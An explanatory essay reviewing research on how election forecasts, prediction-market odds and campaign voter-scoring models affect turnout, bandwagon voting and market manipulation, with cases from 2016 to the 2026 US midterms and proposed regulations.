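Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel an invented US Senate race in which candidate A shared most of the respondent's views. Some people saw A's expected vote share, which varied at random between 45 and 55 percent, some saw her chance of winning, which ranged from 13 to 87 percent, and some saw both. People who read that A would get 55 percent of the vote expected her to get 56.5 percent. People who read the equivalent forecast, an 87 percent chance of winning, expected her to get 64.6 percent, a landslide. On average, people who saw only a chance of winning were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win than people who saw only a vote share.

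The two formats were not strictly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points, and a candidate at 55 percent with an error that small would be nearly certain to win, not 87 percent likely. Showing the margin of error didn't change people's answers. The difference between the formats can't explain the misreading, because an 87 percent chance of winning fits an expected share of 64.6 percent only if forecasts typically miss by about 13 points.

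Answers to another question in the same survey are harder to reconcile with the idea that probabilities make people overconfident. When asked how likely A was to win, people who had read that her chance was 87 percent answered 69.9 percent on average, while those who had read that her vote share was 55 percent answered 59.6 percent. The probability therefore gave readers a better idea of A's chances but a worse idea of her margin, and its effect on turnout depends on which of these they act on. A reader who stays at home because she expects a landslide has been misled, but one who thinks about the risk of losing still sees more risk than the forecast implied. Many respondents may not distinguish vote share from the chance of winning, since 38 percent gave the same number for both.

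Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, found the same confusion with a real forecast. In the days before the 2022 French presidential election, they showed 2,934 people different versions of *The Economist*'s forecast, or no forecast. People tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Seeing only the projected shares lowered their estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost 5 points, towards the actual result, while seeing only his probability of reaching the run-off raised them by a similar amount. Yet either format helped people name the two candidates who would reach the run-off, and seeing both helped most. The experiment measured expectations, so it leaves open whether anyone would have voted differently.

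### A game in which voting costs a dollar

Westwood and colleagues could learn little about turnout from their survey, because about 93 percent of respondents said they would vote whatever forecast they saw. Saying this takes no effort, so the researchers recruited 1,171 people for a five-round game in which voting cost money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random in each round. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and then gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw each team's projected vote share and chance of winning, which the researchers had drawn at random.

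Players voted less as the odds moved away from even. When the chance of winning was 20 points from even, such as 70 percent, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Projected vote share had no detectable effect, but this is limited evidence that it doesn't matter, because the estimated effects per point were similar. Voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point that the odds moved from even and by 0.13 for each point that the vote share did. The vote share never moved more than ten points, and its estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Vote shares also move much less than odds do in real elections.

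The players weren't calculating P. They earned $4 more if their side won, and voting cost $1, so voting made money on average only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. In a follow-up with 238 people, the researchers told players they were in groups of various sizes, from about 30 to about 500 members. The chance of deciding the round in such groups is far below one in four, so a player who wanted only money would almost never have voted. Many voted anyway, and turnout did not change with group size. People seem to have a rough sense that their vote might matter, which a lopsided forecast weakens. Acting on that sense lost players money in this game, so extreme forecasts pushed them towards the more profitable choice of not voting. Real citizens have reasons to vote that the payoffs left out, so the same push could make them worse off.

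Players whose team was far ahead and players whose team was far behind reacted about equally, as far as the data can show. A forecast that discourages both sides equally leaves the margin roughly unchanged, so Westwood and colleagues' argument that forecasts hurt Clinton in 2016 depends on her supporters having seen more of them. The evidence for this is indirect. The audiences of the main sites that published win probabilities leaned left, and more than 30 percent of Democrats in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, expected her to win comfortably, the highest share in any of the close elections since 2000. But Democrats could have got their confidence from polls, pundits or friends.

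### Voting after the result is known

Until 2005, French citizens in the Caribbean, French Guiana and Polynesia learned the results of presidential elections from mainland exit polls before or during their own voting. In 2002 the defeated candidate Lionel Jospin resigned from office before they had voted. A 2005 reform moved their vote to the Saturday before the mainland's. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories with French territories further east, where people voted without exit poll results both before and after the reform. Turnout in the west rose from 46 percent in 2002 to 65 percent in 2007, while turnout in the east rose from 55 to 64 percent.

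Morton and colleagues' main estimate is that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and other versions of the calculation give 6 to 18. The paper's conclusion gives 12, a figure that other researchers often repeat. The comparison covers only five western territories. As a check, Morton and colleagues looked at parliamentary elections, in which the mainland's result does not decide who will represent an overseas district, and found no significant change after the reform. This is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error was about ten points either way.

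The effect is large because the information was nearly perfect. The mainland has about 96 percent of the French population, and the estimates broadcast at 8 p.m. were usually within a fraction of a point of the final result. A voter in Guadeloupe could be almost certain that her vote would not change the outcome. A forecast leaves some doubt even when it gives a candidate a 99 percent chance of winning, so the 11 points are best read as an upper limit on how much a forecast reduces turnout through complacency. They may also include more than individual complacency, since party workers have little reason to knock on doors after the winner has been announced on television.

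Smaller leaks have had smaller effects. During the French run-off of May 2017, Belgian and Swiss media, which French law does not bind, published exit polls while people were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different hours with the first round and earlier elections, and estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after the leak. In the United States, researchers have debated since 1980 whether calling the election for Ronald Reagan before polls closed in the west kept people there from voting, and their findings are mixed.

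### Telling people that a race is close

Surveys provide only weak evidence that expecting a close race makes people more likely to vote. Fowler found that between 1952 and 2008, Americans who expected a close presidential race were 7 percentage points more likely to vote than those who didn't. But the gap shrank to 4 points when he controlled for whether they had voted in the previous election, and to 2 when he added education, age and political knowledge. Even that gap could arise because deciding to vote leads people to expect a close race, since they may like to think their votes will count.

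In 2010, an election for the Massachusetts state legislature ended in a tie and had to be held again. Before the new election, Enos and Fowler (2014), in *Pivotality and Turnout*, had callers tell a random selection of voters about the tie and that the new race would probably be close too. The tie made the message that every vote counts unusually credible, but the calls had little effect on turnout, and that effect came mostly from people who already voted often. The callers reached only 936 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

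Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *One in a Million*. Before the 2010 elections for governor, they surveyed voters in 13 states and showed each of them a real poll. Some saw the poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates, and others saw the one with the widest. People greatly overestimated the chance of a very close race at the start. The median respondent put the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide it at 10 percent. The close poll raised this estimate by 2.5 points on average, so people had read it and at least partly believed it. Official records showed no effect on whether they voted.

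That result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the calculus of voting. These voters thought that P was large, and they behaved as before when they changed their minds about it, so the usual explanation for a weak effect, that P is too small to matter, does not fit. Presumably duty and habit determined whether most of them voted.

Four years later Gerber and colleagues mailed postcards with a close or a not-close poll to about 125,000 people, and compared their turnout within a sample of 1.38 million. They again found no significant difference, and this time could rule out an effect of more than 0.8 percentage points. Some recipients surely threw the postcards away unread. Westwood and colleagues point to a telephone experiment by Daniel Biggers and others, in which news of a closer race raised turnout among the people who answered. However, the 2010 survey showed people the poll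 on a screen and confirmed that they had absorbed it, and it also found no significant difference in turnout.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used differences in how Swiss regional newspapers covered referendum polls, and found higher turnout where people could read that a vote would be close. According to the essay *When Predictions Become News* (2025), the increase was only a few percentage points. Gerber and colleagues warn that newspapers may print more polls where readers already care about the vote, and that neighbours may press one another to take part. That pressure would still be an effect of publishing the poll, even if people's own estimates of P had little to do with it.

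Close races can also raise turnout because campaigns target close states. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the states they targeted most heavily, mainly through ground campaigning. Combining their two experiments, Gerber and colleagues conclude that voters' own perceptions of closeness account for at most 13 percent of the link between closeness and turnout. Forecasts could therefore affect turnout more by influencing campaigns than by influencing voters directly. Officials read forecasts too. James Comey, the FBI director at the time, later said that his certainty that Clinton would win was behind his decision to tell Congress, shortly before the 2016 election, that he was reopening the inquiry into her emails.

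### Why the game and the postcards disagree

The simplest explanation is that players in the game feel almost no duty to vote (D). Fowler argues that a change in the chance of casting the deciding vote (P) can affect only people who care a lot about the result and for whom the burden of voting just outweighs the sense of duty. Nearly every player was in that position, because the researchers had set the cost and the reward to make voting a real choice. In an election for governor, most people either vote every time or hardly ever vote, so a poll can't change many people's decisions about whether to vote.

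The game also showed players the forecast when it was most likely to affect their choices. They saw the odds seconds before deciding and had little other information. The odds also changed a lot between rounds, which must have drawn attention to them. A voter who gets a postcard hears other news and her spouse's opinions, and perhaps talks to a party volunteer, before she decides.

But the two experiments also tested different messages. Gerber and colleagues showed people polls, which report vote shares, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. None of the field experiments described here gave voters a win probability and then checked whether they voted. The results could therefore all be right, because a ten-point lead in a poll may have no effect while an "87 percent" chance of winning persuades a few people that the race is a landslide. Westwood and colleagues say that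 their findings need a field experiment. It would cost little by the standards of political campaigns, since it could use the same postcards with a win probability in place of the poll result, but it would raise an ethical question if it changed whether people voted.

Until somebody runs it, the field evidence deserves more weight in judging the size of the effect, because it measures votes in real elections. The game is better evidence that probabilities can discourage people from voting.

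### Bandwagon effects

A bandwagon effect can occur in two ways. Voters may switch to the likely winner, or the likely winner's existing supporters may turn out in greater numbers while the other side's supporters are discouraged from voting. Only switching requires voters to change their preferences, and the two effects are difficult to separate in election results.

Morton and colleagues looked for a bandwagon effect in the same French territories. Before the reform, a bigger lead on the mainland went with a bigger lead for the same candidate in the western territories. After the reform, the relationship reversed. They call this the best available evidence of a bandwagon effect, but concede that they can't tell whether voters switched candidates or different people turned out. The evidence is still thin, because their data after the reform cover only two elections of two rounds each, so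 the reversed relationship rests on four mainland results. The candidates' particular appeal overseas in 2007 and 2012 could easily have produced it.

Bandwagon effects should be stronger in primaries, because the candidates belong to one party and voters can't use party loyalty to choose between them. Morton and colleagues describe a study of the 2008 California primary in which Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra compared precincts where everyone had to vote by mail with precincts where people could wait. Barack Obama, the front-runner, did worse in the mail-only precincts, and candidates who had already dropped out did better. The second finding shows that late voters use what they learn, but avoiding a candidate who has quit is not a bandwagon effect.

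Direct experiments on preferences are few and rather small. Before the 1992 presidential election, Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar randomly showed about 400 voters one of two polls. The poll they saw affected which candidate they preferred, but not whether they intended to vote. Barnfield and colleagues cite several studies in which polls affected voting in multiparty systems, but describe the evidence on polls and behaviour as mixed overall. Such effects are harder to interpret when there are many parties. A voter who switches to a larger party because polls show that her small party will miss the threshold for seats may simply want her vote to count.

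In laboratory elections, supporters of the leading side often turn out at higher rates than supporters of the trailing side, contrary to theory. If everyone weighs the chance of casting the deciding vote (P) against the cost of voting (C), supporters of the leading side should vote less because they can rely on one another, while supporters of the trailing side have fewer allies to rely on and should vote more. Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, with eight sessions of 21 students at Osaka University. The students formed one "state" in an imaginary federation, and a computer played the voters of two others. Each student stated the highest cost at which she would vote, and the computer then drew a cost at random. She earned 1,000 yen, before any voting cost, if her side won.

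In one set-up, about 35 percent of the students' state supported the weaker candidate, and the winner of each state took all its electoral votes. Theory predicted turnout of 37 percent among the weaker candidate's supporters and 30 percent among the stronger one's. The actual figures were 18 and 44 percent. Across 13 set-ups with a clear majority, turnout in the minority fell significantly short of the prediction in 10 under the winner-take-all rule, and in 11 when states divided their electoral votes in proportion. Turnout in the majority significantly exceeded the prediction in only 4 and 6 of the 13, respectively, so the main effect was lower turnout among the weaker candidate's supporters. Hizen and colleagues note that most earlier experiments also found higher turnout on the stronger side, although a well-known one by David Levine and Thomas Palfrey found the reverse.

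Unlike Westwood's players, these students did not become complacent when they were ahead. One possible reason is that the students knew how many people shared their preference, whereas Westwood's players saw a numerical forecast of the round's result. Whatever the reason, it is risky to assume that a forecast hurts the candidate it favours. If a forecast reduces turnout more among the trailing candidate's supporters than among the leader's, one that gave Clinton a 71 percent chance of winning would have helped her.

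### How large an effect could decide a race

Suppose two candidates in a state have a million supporters each, and 60 percent of each side votes. If a forecast lowers turnout by one percentage point only among the favourite's supporters, she loses 10,000 votes and finishes 0.84 points behind. If it lowers turnout equally on both sides, the candidates stay tied. In 2016 Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points, Michigan by 0.2 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and winning all three would have made her president. A one-point drop in turnout on one side is enough to change the result of an election that close. If only a quarter of the favourite's supporters follow the forecast, it has to lower turnout among them by four points to have the same effect, which is slightly more than the effect of a 70 percent chance in the game.

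Even the largest field experiment can't rule out an effect big enough to matter at these margins. Gerber and colleagues put a limit of 0.8 points on the effect of their postcards on turnout. An effect of that size would shift the margin in the imaginary state by 0.67 points if it all fell on one side. A one-sided fall in turnout of only about a quarter of a point would shift it by 0.2 points, the margin in Michigan. If the postcards' true effect was close to zero, the study would have had to be roughly ten times as large to rule out a quarter-point effect.

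The same arithmetic gives a rough slope for the response function, R. Suppose 55 percent of voters support a candidate, and a forecaster publishes 55 percent, with an 87 percent chance of winning, instead of a tie. If all her supporters react as players did in the game and her opponents don't react, she gets about 52.2 percent, so each extra point in the forecast lowers her share by a little over half a point. If her supporters react only as much as the postcard results allow, and the two polls on the postcards differed by a similar amount, she gets about 54.7 percent, and each extra point lowers her share by at most a fifteenth of a point. The true slope is probably no steeper than this smaller figure, because many supporters never see a forecast and some opponents lose heart too. At that slope, complacency would make a published forecast of 52 percent wrong by little more than a tenth of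 a point, much less than the ordinary error of a poll.

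## Prediction markets and live odds in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Prediction markets also publish a candidate's chance of winning, but the number comes from traders. On September 1, 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* showed a 53 percent chance that Democrats would take the US Senate, and a $100 bet would return $190 if they did. The percentage was the price, in cents, of a contract that pays $1 if Democrats win and nothing if they lose. Traders who think the chance is higher than 53 percent expect to profit by buying at 53 cents, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

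Converting prices to probabilities is imprecise. Two days before the 2024 presidential election, Fortune (2024) reported that a contract on Kamala Harris cost 54 cents on the market PredictIt and one on Donald Trump cost 51, so the implied probabilities added up to 105 percent. On Kalshi, a rival market, Trump led by 51 percent to 49, but his odds had been 64.6 percent the previous Tuesday. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a paper from October 2026, notes that the link between a price and traders' average belief depends on how the market works, how rich the traders are and how they feel about risk. It also sets out conditions under which traders who don't resemble the electorate can still forecast its vote.

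### The loop that critics fear

If a large purchase raises a candidate's price and television reports the rise, some viewers may conclude that she is winning and switch to her. Her polls then improve, and the price rises again. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) adds that journalists may use the price as shorthand for momentum or decline. If the rise instead makes her supporters complacent, the effect reverses and the price moves back towards even odds.

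News organisations now routinely supply the second step. CNN has a partnership with Kalshi, and Polymarket has deals with Dow Jones and Substack (Yoon, 2026, *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*). *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports that networks added market prices to their midterm coverage although 60 percent of Americans oppose betting on election results.

Market odds given as percentages are easy to mistake for vote shares, the misreading that Westwood and colleagues found. In the 2026 Senate race in Maine, a poll had Democrat Troy Jackson leading Susan Collins 49 to 46, while Polymarket gave his party a 68 percent chance of winning, according to Tufts Now's *Could prediction markets replace election polling* (2026). Both numbers could be right, but anyone who reads 68 percent as a vote share will expect a landslide.

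The loop sustains itself only if each round is at least as big as the last. If 55 percent of the vote corresponds to an 87 percent chance of winning, as in Westwood's experiment, then in an even race one extra point of vote share adds about 9 points to a candidate's chance of winning. A 10-point jump in the price would therefore be justified only if it won the candidate about 1.1 points of vote share, or more than two points of margin. That would be a remarkable response in a country where most people vote for the same party every time. If the jump won the candidate only a tenth of a point, it would justify a rise of about one point, and traders who understood this would sell until most of the jump had gone. In the last days of a campaign, less uncertainty remains, so each point of vote share changes the chance of winning by more, but the loop also has less time to repeat.

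### Models and markets copy each other

Prediction-market traders and some statistical forecasters use each other's numbers. On the night of the US midterms in November 2018, FiveThirtyEight ran a model that updated its forecast as votes came in. The model gave too much weight to partial counts and briefly made Republicans the favourites to keep the House of Representatives, which Democrats won comfortably. The Republicans' odds on PredictIt also rose, as did US government bond yields. Traders could see the early counts for themselves, so some might have made the same mistake without the model, and the order of events alone isn't enough to tell how much of the movement it caused. FiveThirtyEight's staff switched the model to a more cautious setting that evening.

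Market prices can also influence forecasts by design. Election Tracker Live's *Our Final Calls for the 2026 Midterms* (2026) puts expert ratings, polling averages and market prices on one scale and averages them. If the three carry equal weight, anyone who pushes a market price up by 9 points raises the forecast by 3. Traders who consult the forecast are partly seeing old market prices.

Agreement between prediction markets and polls is weaker evidence than it seems, because traders start from the same polls. At best, it is a sign that traders know of no good reason to distrust the polls. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, liked having market prices as a "gut check" on whether the polls were overcounting Democrats, though he doubted that the prices added much.

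### Attempts to move the price

In 1916, when Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson in the New York betting market, Democrats called the market rigged and newspapers printed the accusation. Wilson went on to win the election. *When Predictions Become News* describes this case and several better-documented ones.

Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, the Free Democratic Party's local headquarters emailed its members and asked them to buy the party's contracts in a market that predicted vote shares. The party stood at 4.23 percent, and the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* was printing the prices every day. The email said that many citizens took the market for an opinion poll. A party generally needs 5 percent of the vote to enter a German state parliament, so sympathisers would have taken a price above 5 as a sign that their votes would not be wasted. The party received 2.2 percent of the vote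 in the election.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential election. One trader repeatedly placed oversized orders for a preferred candidate. Each order briefly raised the price, but other traders sold at the inflated price and brought it back down, and the manipulator lost money. On October 23, 2012, someone bought enough Mitt Romney contracts on the exchange Intrade to raise his price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. The price soon fell back, and the press hardly noticed. The buyer's identity and motive remain unconfirmed.

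In 2024, large bets raised Trump's price on Polymarket well above what the polls seemed to justify, and the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether someone was running an influence campaign. The buyer turned out to be a French investor who had commissioned his own polls and apparently wanted to make money. Someone who trusts his private polls has reason to keep buying until the price reflects them, and outsiders can't distinguish that from manipulation. *When Predictions Become News* argues that suspicion of manipulation could do more damage than the trades.

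A thick market, with many orders waiting near the current price, costs more to manipulate than a thin one. In December 2025, raising JD Vance's price in Kalshi's market on the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little over $30,000, and other traders would probably have reversed the move at once. The market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race was thin, with few waiting orders and a wide gap between bids and offers, so a small purchase could have moved the price a lot, and few traders were around to move it back.

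A standard simplification treats the price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. If everyone else gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning, a trader with a tenth of the money who bids as though the chance were 90 percent moves the price from 50 to 54. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reaches a similar result with an agent-based simulation of traders with different budgets and knowledge. A rich trader with a biased view shifts the price roughly in proportion to his share of the money, and the shift lasts longer when the other traders follow the crowd or learn slowly.

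It is less clear how readily real bettors follow the crowd. In a published study, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race, and their average effect on other people's betting was close to zero. The law professor Eric Talley describes a stronger result in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026), citing research by Camerer in which one large bet on a horse led other people to back it.

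### Money and mischief in the 2026 midterms

Traders bet more than $1.48 billion on the elections of November 3, 2026, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Kalshi's election markets alone took more than $2.5 billion in the 2026 cycle, compared with $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on congressional races up to August 10 and found that 87 percent had drawn less than $10,000. In 69 percent of those small markets that still had open orders, $100 was enough to move the price by five cents or more. Someone could therefore have spent $100 to raise an obscure candidate's publicly displayed chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent.

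A few accounts also did most of the trading. By August, the top 1 percent of Polymarket accounts, or "wallets", had made 68 percent of the congressional volume, and ten wallets had made 17 percent. Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* that the top 1 percent's share had reached 70 percent by the end of September, compared with 83 percent in 2024. One person can open several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated. This does not prove manipulation, since a market in which a few well-informed people place most of the bets could be very accurate. It does weaken a Kalshi spokesperson's claim that the data are "bottom-up, not elites-driven", although only Polymarket publishes the wallet records needed to check.

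In late summer a fake company called Median Strategies released polls of the Los Angeles mayoral race and of elections in Wisconsin and Nevada, using numbers its 21-year-old creator had made up. Several news organisations reported the polls as real, and Mayor Karen Bass, whom the polls favoured, shared them on social media. Many people assumed the creator was trying to move betting odds. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* cites people with knowledge of the records who found no trades by him on those races at Kalshi and no sign of a Polymarket account, though Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously. He denied betting and called the polls a social experiment.

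Kalshi argued that the affair reflected well on its markets. Its spokesman said that the markets "barely reacted at all" while newsrooms and campaigns fell for the poll, because traders lose money when they act on bad information. The company also described a trader who put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Both examples come from Kalshi's own analysis, and the second doesn't show that smaller markets are as resilient, since $100 can move the odds in thousands of them.

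Some candidates bet on themselves. In August Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican running for Congress in North Carolina, for trading on her own race and suspended her for three years. Analysts also worry that candidates will advertise good odds to donors, as they already do with good polls, and that a wealthy supporter could first place bets to raise those odds.

Election officials have a different worry, that voters will distrust results that don't match the odds. During the count in the Los Angeles primary, online influencers pointed to odds that had favoured Pratt for second place and accused officials of cheating him out of the run-off. In a survey by a network of election officials, more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in a result that differed from the odds, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of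 voting* (2026). Administrators discussed telling the public plainly that odds are neither polls nor vote counts. In Delaware County, outside Philadelphia, the elections director asked for the poll workers' oath to include a pledge not to trade on prediction markets.

### The final odds and the results

Democrats won both chambers in 2026. Morris (2026) compared the final probabilities in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. He heads one of the forecasting sites, so he has an interest in the comparison.

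| Source of the odds | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* (model) | 92–93% | about 50% |

Morris ranks the forecasts by squared error, known as the Brier score. For the Senate, the scores are 0.032 for Silver Bulletin, 0.043 for his own site and 0.056 for Polymarket. But with only one result per chamber, the best score goes to whichever forecast was most confident in the winning party, so a forecast of 100 percent for that party would have beaten them all.

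Individual races allow a better test. A *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets were no more accurate than statistical forecasts for most of the campaign, then became more accurate near election day as the polls became outdated. The earlier prices had the most time to change the outcomes they predicted, by affecting coverage, donations and votes, but they were mostly no more accurate than the statistical forecasts.

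The best-known miss came in South Carolina, where both markets gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70 percent chance of winning on the afternoon of the vote, but she lost to Annie Andrews. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) noted that the platforms had already said that unlikely events often happen, and they are right that one upset can't discredit a 70 percent forecast. By the same reasoning, Polymarket's claim of 98 percent accuracy on the day before an election means little unless we know how many of the races were for safe seats.

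No one yet knows whether the odds changed any votes in November, and no study of their effect on turnout or vote choice appears to have come out by early December. The closest evidence is a pre-election survey supported by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in this survey, market odds shifted voters' views of which candidates are electable. Voters can change those views without changing how they vote, much as people in Gerber's experiments did when they learned that a race was close. As with other bandwagon effects, the odds are more likely to change votes in a primary.

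Odds could also affect an election without voters seeing them. Santa Clara University's *The Viability Trap* argues that a candidate can lose news coverage and donations, and therefore visibility, when markets give her low odds of winning. This seems more plausible to me than a mass bandwagon, because donors and editors look for signs of viability and far fewer people have to react.

### Proposed rules

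*When Predictions Become News* proposes that broadcasters adopt a liquidity floor, reporting prices only from markets where moving the price would be expensive. Its author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi. The rule would keep most congressional markets off the air, but their prices would stay online. Races with thin markets often have few polls, so people who see a misleading price there have little to compare it with.

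Another proposal in the essay is to display an average price instead of the last trade. If Romney's 8-cent jump on Intrade had lasted ten minutes, an average that weighted each minute of the surrounding hour equally would have risen by only 1.3 cents. Weighting the average by volume, which the essay also suggests, looks like a worse idea because a manipulator's own purchases would count for more. Neither kind of average helps against someone who can afford to hold the price up for days.

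Exchanges could also halt trading after a sharp, unexplained move and reopen with an auction that matches all waiting orders at a single price. This would give other traders time to arrive, but it would also delay the price's response to real news, which also causes sharp moves on election night. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, says that manipulation fails in a highly liquid market with strong traders and the price quickly returns to where it was. The history of liquid markets mostly supports him, but halts are meant for markets with little trading.

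Kalshi already blocks politicians and campaign workers from election trades, and Polymarket says it has surveillance built for political markets. The essay proposes further restrictions, including disclosure rules or bans for campaigns and political committees, and would count money spent on moving a price as campaign spending. Anonymous overseas accounts would make these rules hard to enforce. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, wants regulators to ban all election contracts as contrary to the public interest. The platforms respond that trading on an election barely differs from buying or selling shares ahead of one. Courts have not settled whether states can apply their gambling laws to election contracts, and half of the states have statutes that broadly ban betting on elections.

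Some countries forbid publishing polls just before a vote. A blackout that covered polls but not markets might make matters worse. Rich traders could still commission private polls, as the French investor did, while everyone else would see only the market price. Extending the blackout to markets would require blocking foreign sites, through which exit polls leaked to French voters in 2017. In the United States, a ban on publishing either polls or market prices would probably violate the First Amendment.

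Publishers of statistical forecasts have easier options. They can print the expected vote share beside the chance of winning, which helped French readers most in Barnfield's experiment. They can also hold back a live model until it has enough complete counts. Some companies avoid the problem by having their language models decline to forecast elections. Google went further in 2024 and barred its Gemini chatbot from answering any questions about elections.

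## Models that score voters for campaigns and political advertising

A campaign assigns each registered voter a set of predictive scores, which it uses to decide who gets a visit, a phone call or an advertisement. Voters never see these scores, though they can read election forecasts and market prices.

### What the scores predict

In *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014), David Nickerson, who ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Todd Rogers describe how American campaigns build voter scores. A turnout score is the probability that a person will vote, and a support score is the probability that they prefer the campaign's candidate. A responsiveness score predicts how much a call or visit would change what they do.

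Turnout scores rely mainly on the voter file, the official record of who is registered and which elections each person voted in, though not for whom. Nickerson and Rogers found that once a model includes past voting, most of the data campaigns buy on things like magazine subscriptions and car purchases is useless for predicting turnout, though journalists have written a great deal about it. Up-to-date phone numbers are the most valuable data campaigns buy.

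A campaign produces support scores by asking a sample of voters which candidate they prefer, fitting a model to the answers and applying it to everyone else. A score of 50 means about half of the people with that score support the candidate, though any one of them may have a firm opinion. Responsiveness scores require an experiment in which the campaign contacts a random part of a sample, then compares what the people it contacted do with what the others do.

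### A loop in the voter file

Catalist, a company that supplies data to progressive groups, mapped its clients' contacts with Ohio voters over three presidential elections. In 2004 the clients mostly contacted likely Democrats, including many who were sure to vote and many who almost certainly wouldn't. In 2008 they concentrated on Democrats with low turnout scores, to get them to the polls, and on likely voters with middling support scores, to win them over. By 2012 they were also avoiding people with the lowest turnout scores.

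Campaigns save money by not contacting people with low turnout scores, but this can make a low score self-fulfilling. Suppose a campaign has two equally large groups of supporters. Without any contact, 55 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second would vote. The campaign can afford to call only one group, so it calls the first, which has the higher score, and raises that group's turnout by 3 points. The next voter file records turnout of 58 and 45 percent, a gap of 13 points instead of 10. A new model fitted to that file will score the first group even higher, and its scores will be accurate as long as the campaign keeps calling the same people.

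The gap grows over time if voting is partly a habit. If half of the boost from each call carries over to the next election, the gap goes from 13 points to 14.5, then 15.25, and so on towards 16. If a call affects only one election, the first group votes at 58 percent every time and the gap stays at 13.

Fowler found signs of such a habit in small Mexican municipalities, where a saint's-day festival within two weeks of an election lowered turnout by about 3 percentage points. After 1994 Mexico moved its federal elections from August to July. Turnout stayed low in places with August festivals, even though the festivals no longer fell near election day.

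A campaign that chose people by how much they respond to contact could reverse the loop if the second group responded more. For example, if calls would add 3 points in the first group and 5 in the second, the campaign should call the second, which would shrink the gap between the groups from 10 points to 5.

### Who responds to contact

Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck reanalysed 24 experiments on 1.2 million voters, in which researchers had randomly chosen who would get a letter, a call or a visit. They used records such as age and past voting to estimate how likely each person was to vote without contact. Enos and Fowler (2014) report in *Get out the vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* that contact had a larger effect on frequent voters than on infrequent ones. Frequent voters also tend to be older, whiter and wealthier.

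An earlier version of the study in Fowler's thesis covers 26 treatments. The turnout gap between frequent and infrequent voters widened in 18 of them, significantly in 9, and narrowed significantly in 2. Fowler left out treatments that had not raised turnout overall, so these counts cover only successful methods of contact.

One of the most powerful treatments was a postcard that researchers sent before a 2006 primary in Michigan. They listed the voting records of the recipient's neighbours on it and threatened to share the recipient's own record with them. Turnout rose by 8 percentage points on average. In Fowler's model, the effect was 11.2 points for people two standard deviations above the average likelihood of voting and 4.8 points for people two standard deviations below it. A campaign that wanted the most votes per postcard would have sent it to frequent voters, so choosing recipients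 by responsiveness would have strengthened the loop.

Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, dispute the conclusion about inequality. They reanalysed 122 experiments and found that contact works best on people who are neither nearly certain to vote nor nearly certain to stay at home, though this pattern held only in the United States. They also found that, on average, contact made the people who voted more representative of everyone eligible.

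Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare changes in turnout in percentage points or proportionally. Fowler's figures for the Michigan postcard imply that it raised turnout from about 56 to 67 percent in the high group and from about 4 to 9 percent in the low group. The gap grew from 52 to 58 points, but infrequent voters became a larger share of the electorate because turnout more than doubled in the low group and rose by only a fifth in the high group. That share affects whom politicians need to please, but the gap in points matters more for the feedback loop because campaigns rank people by their probability of voting.

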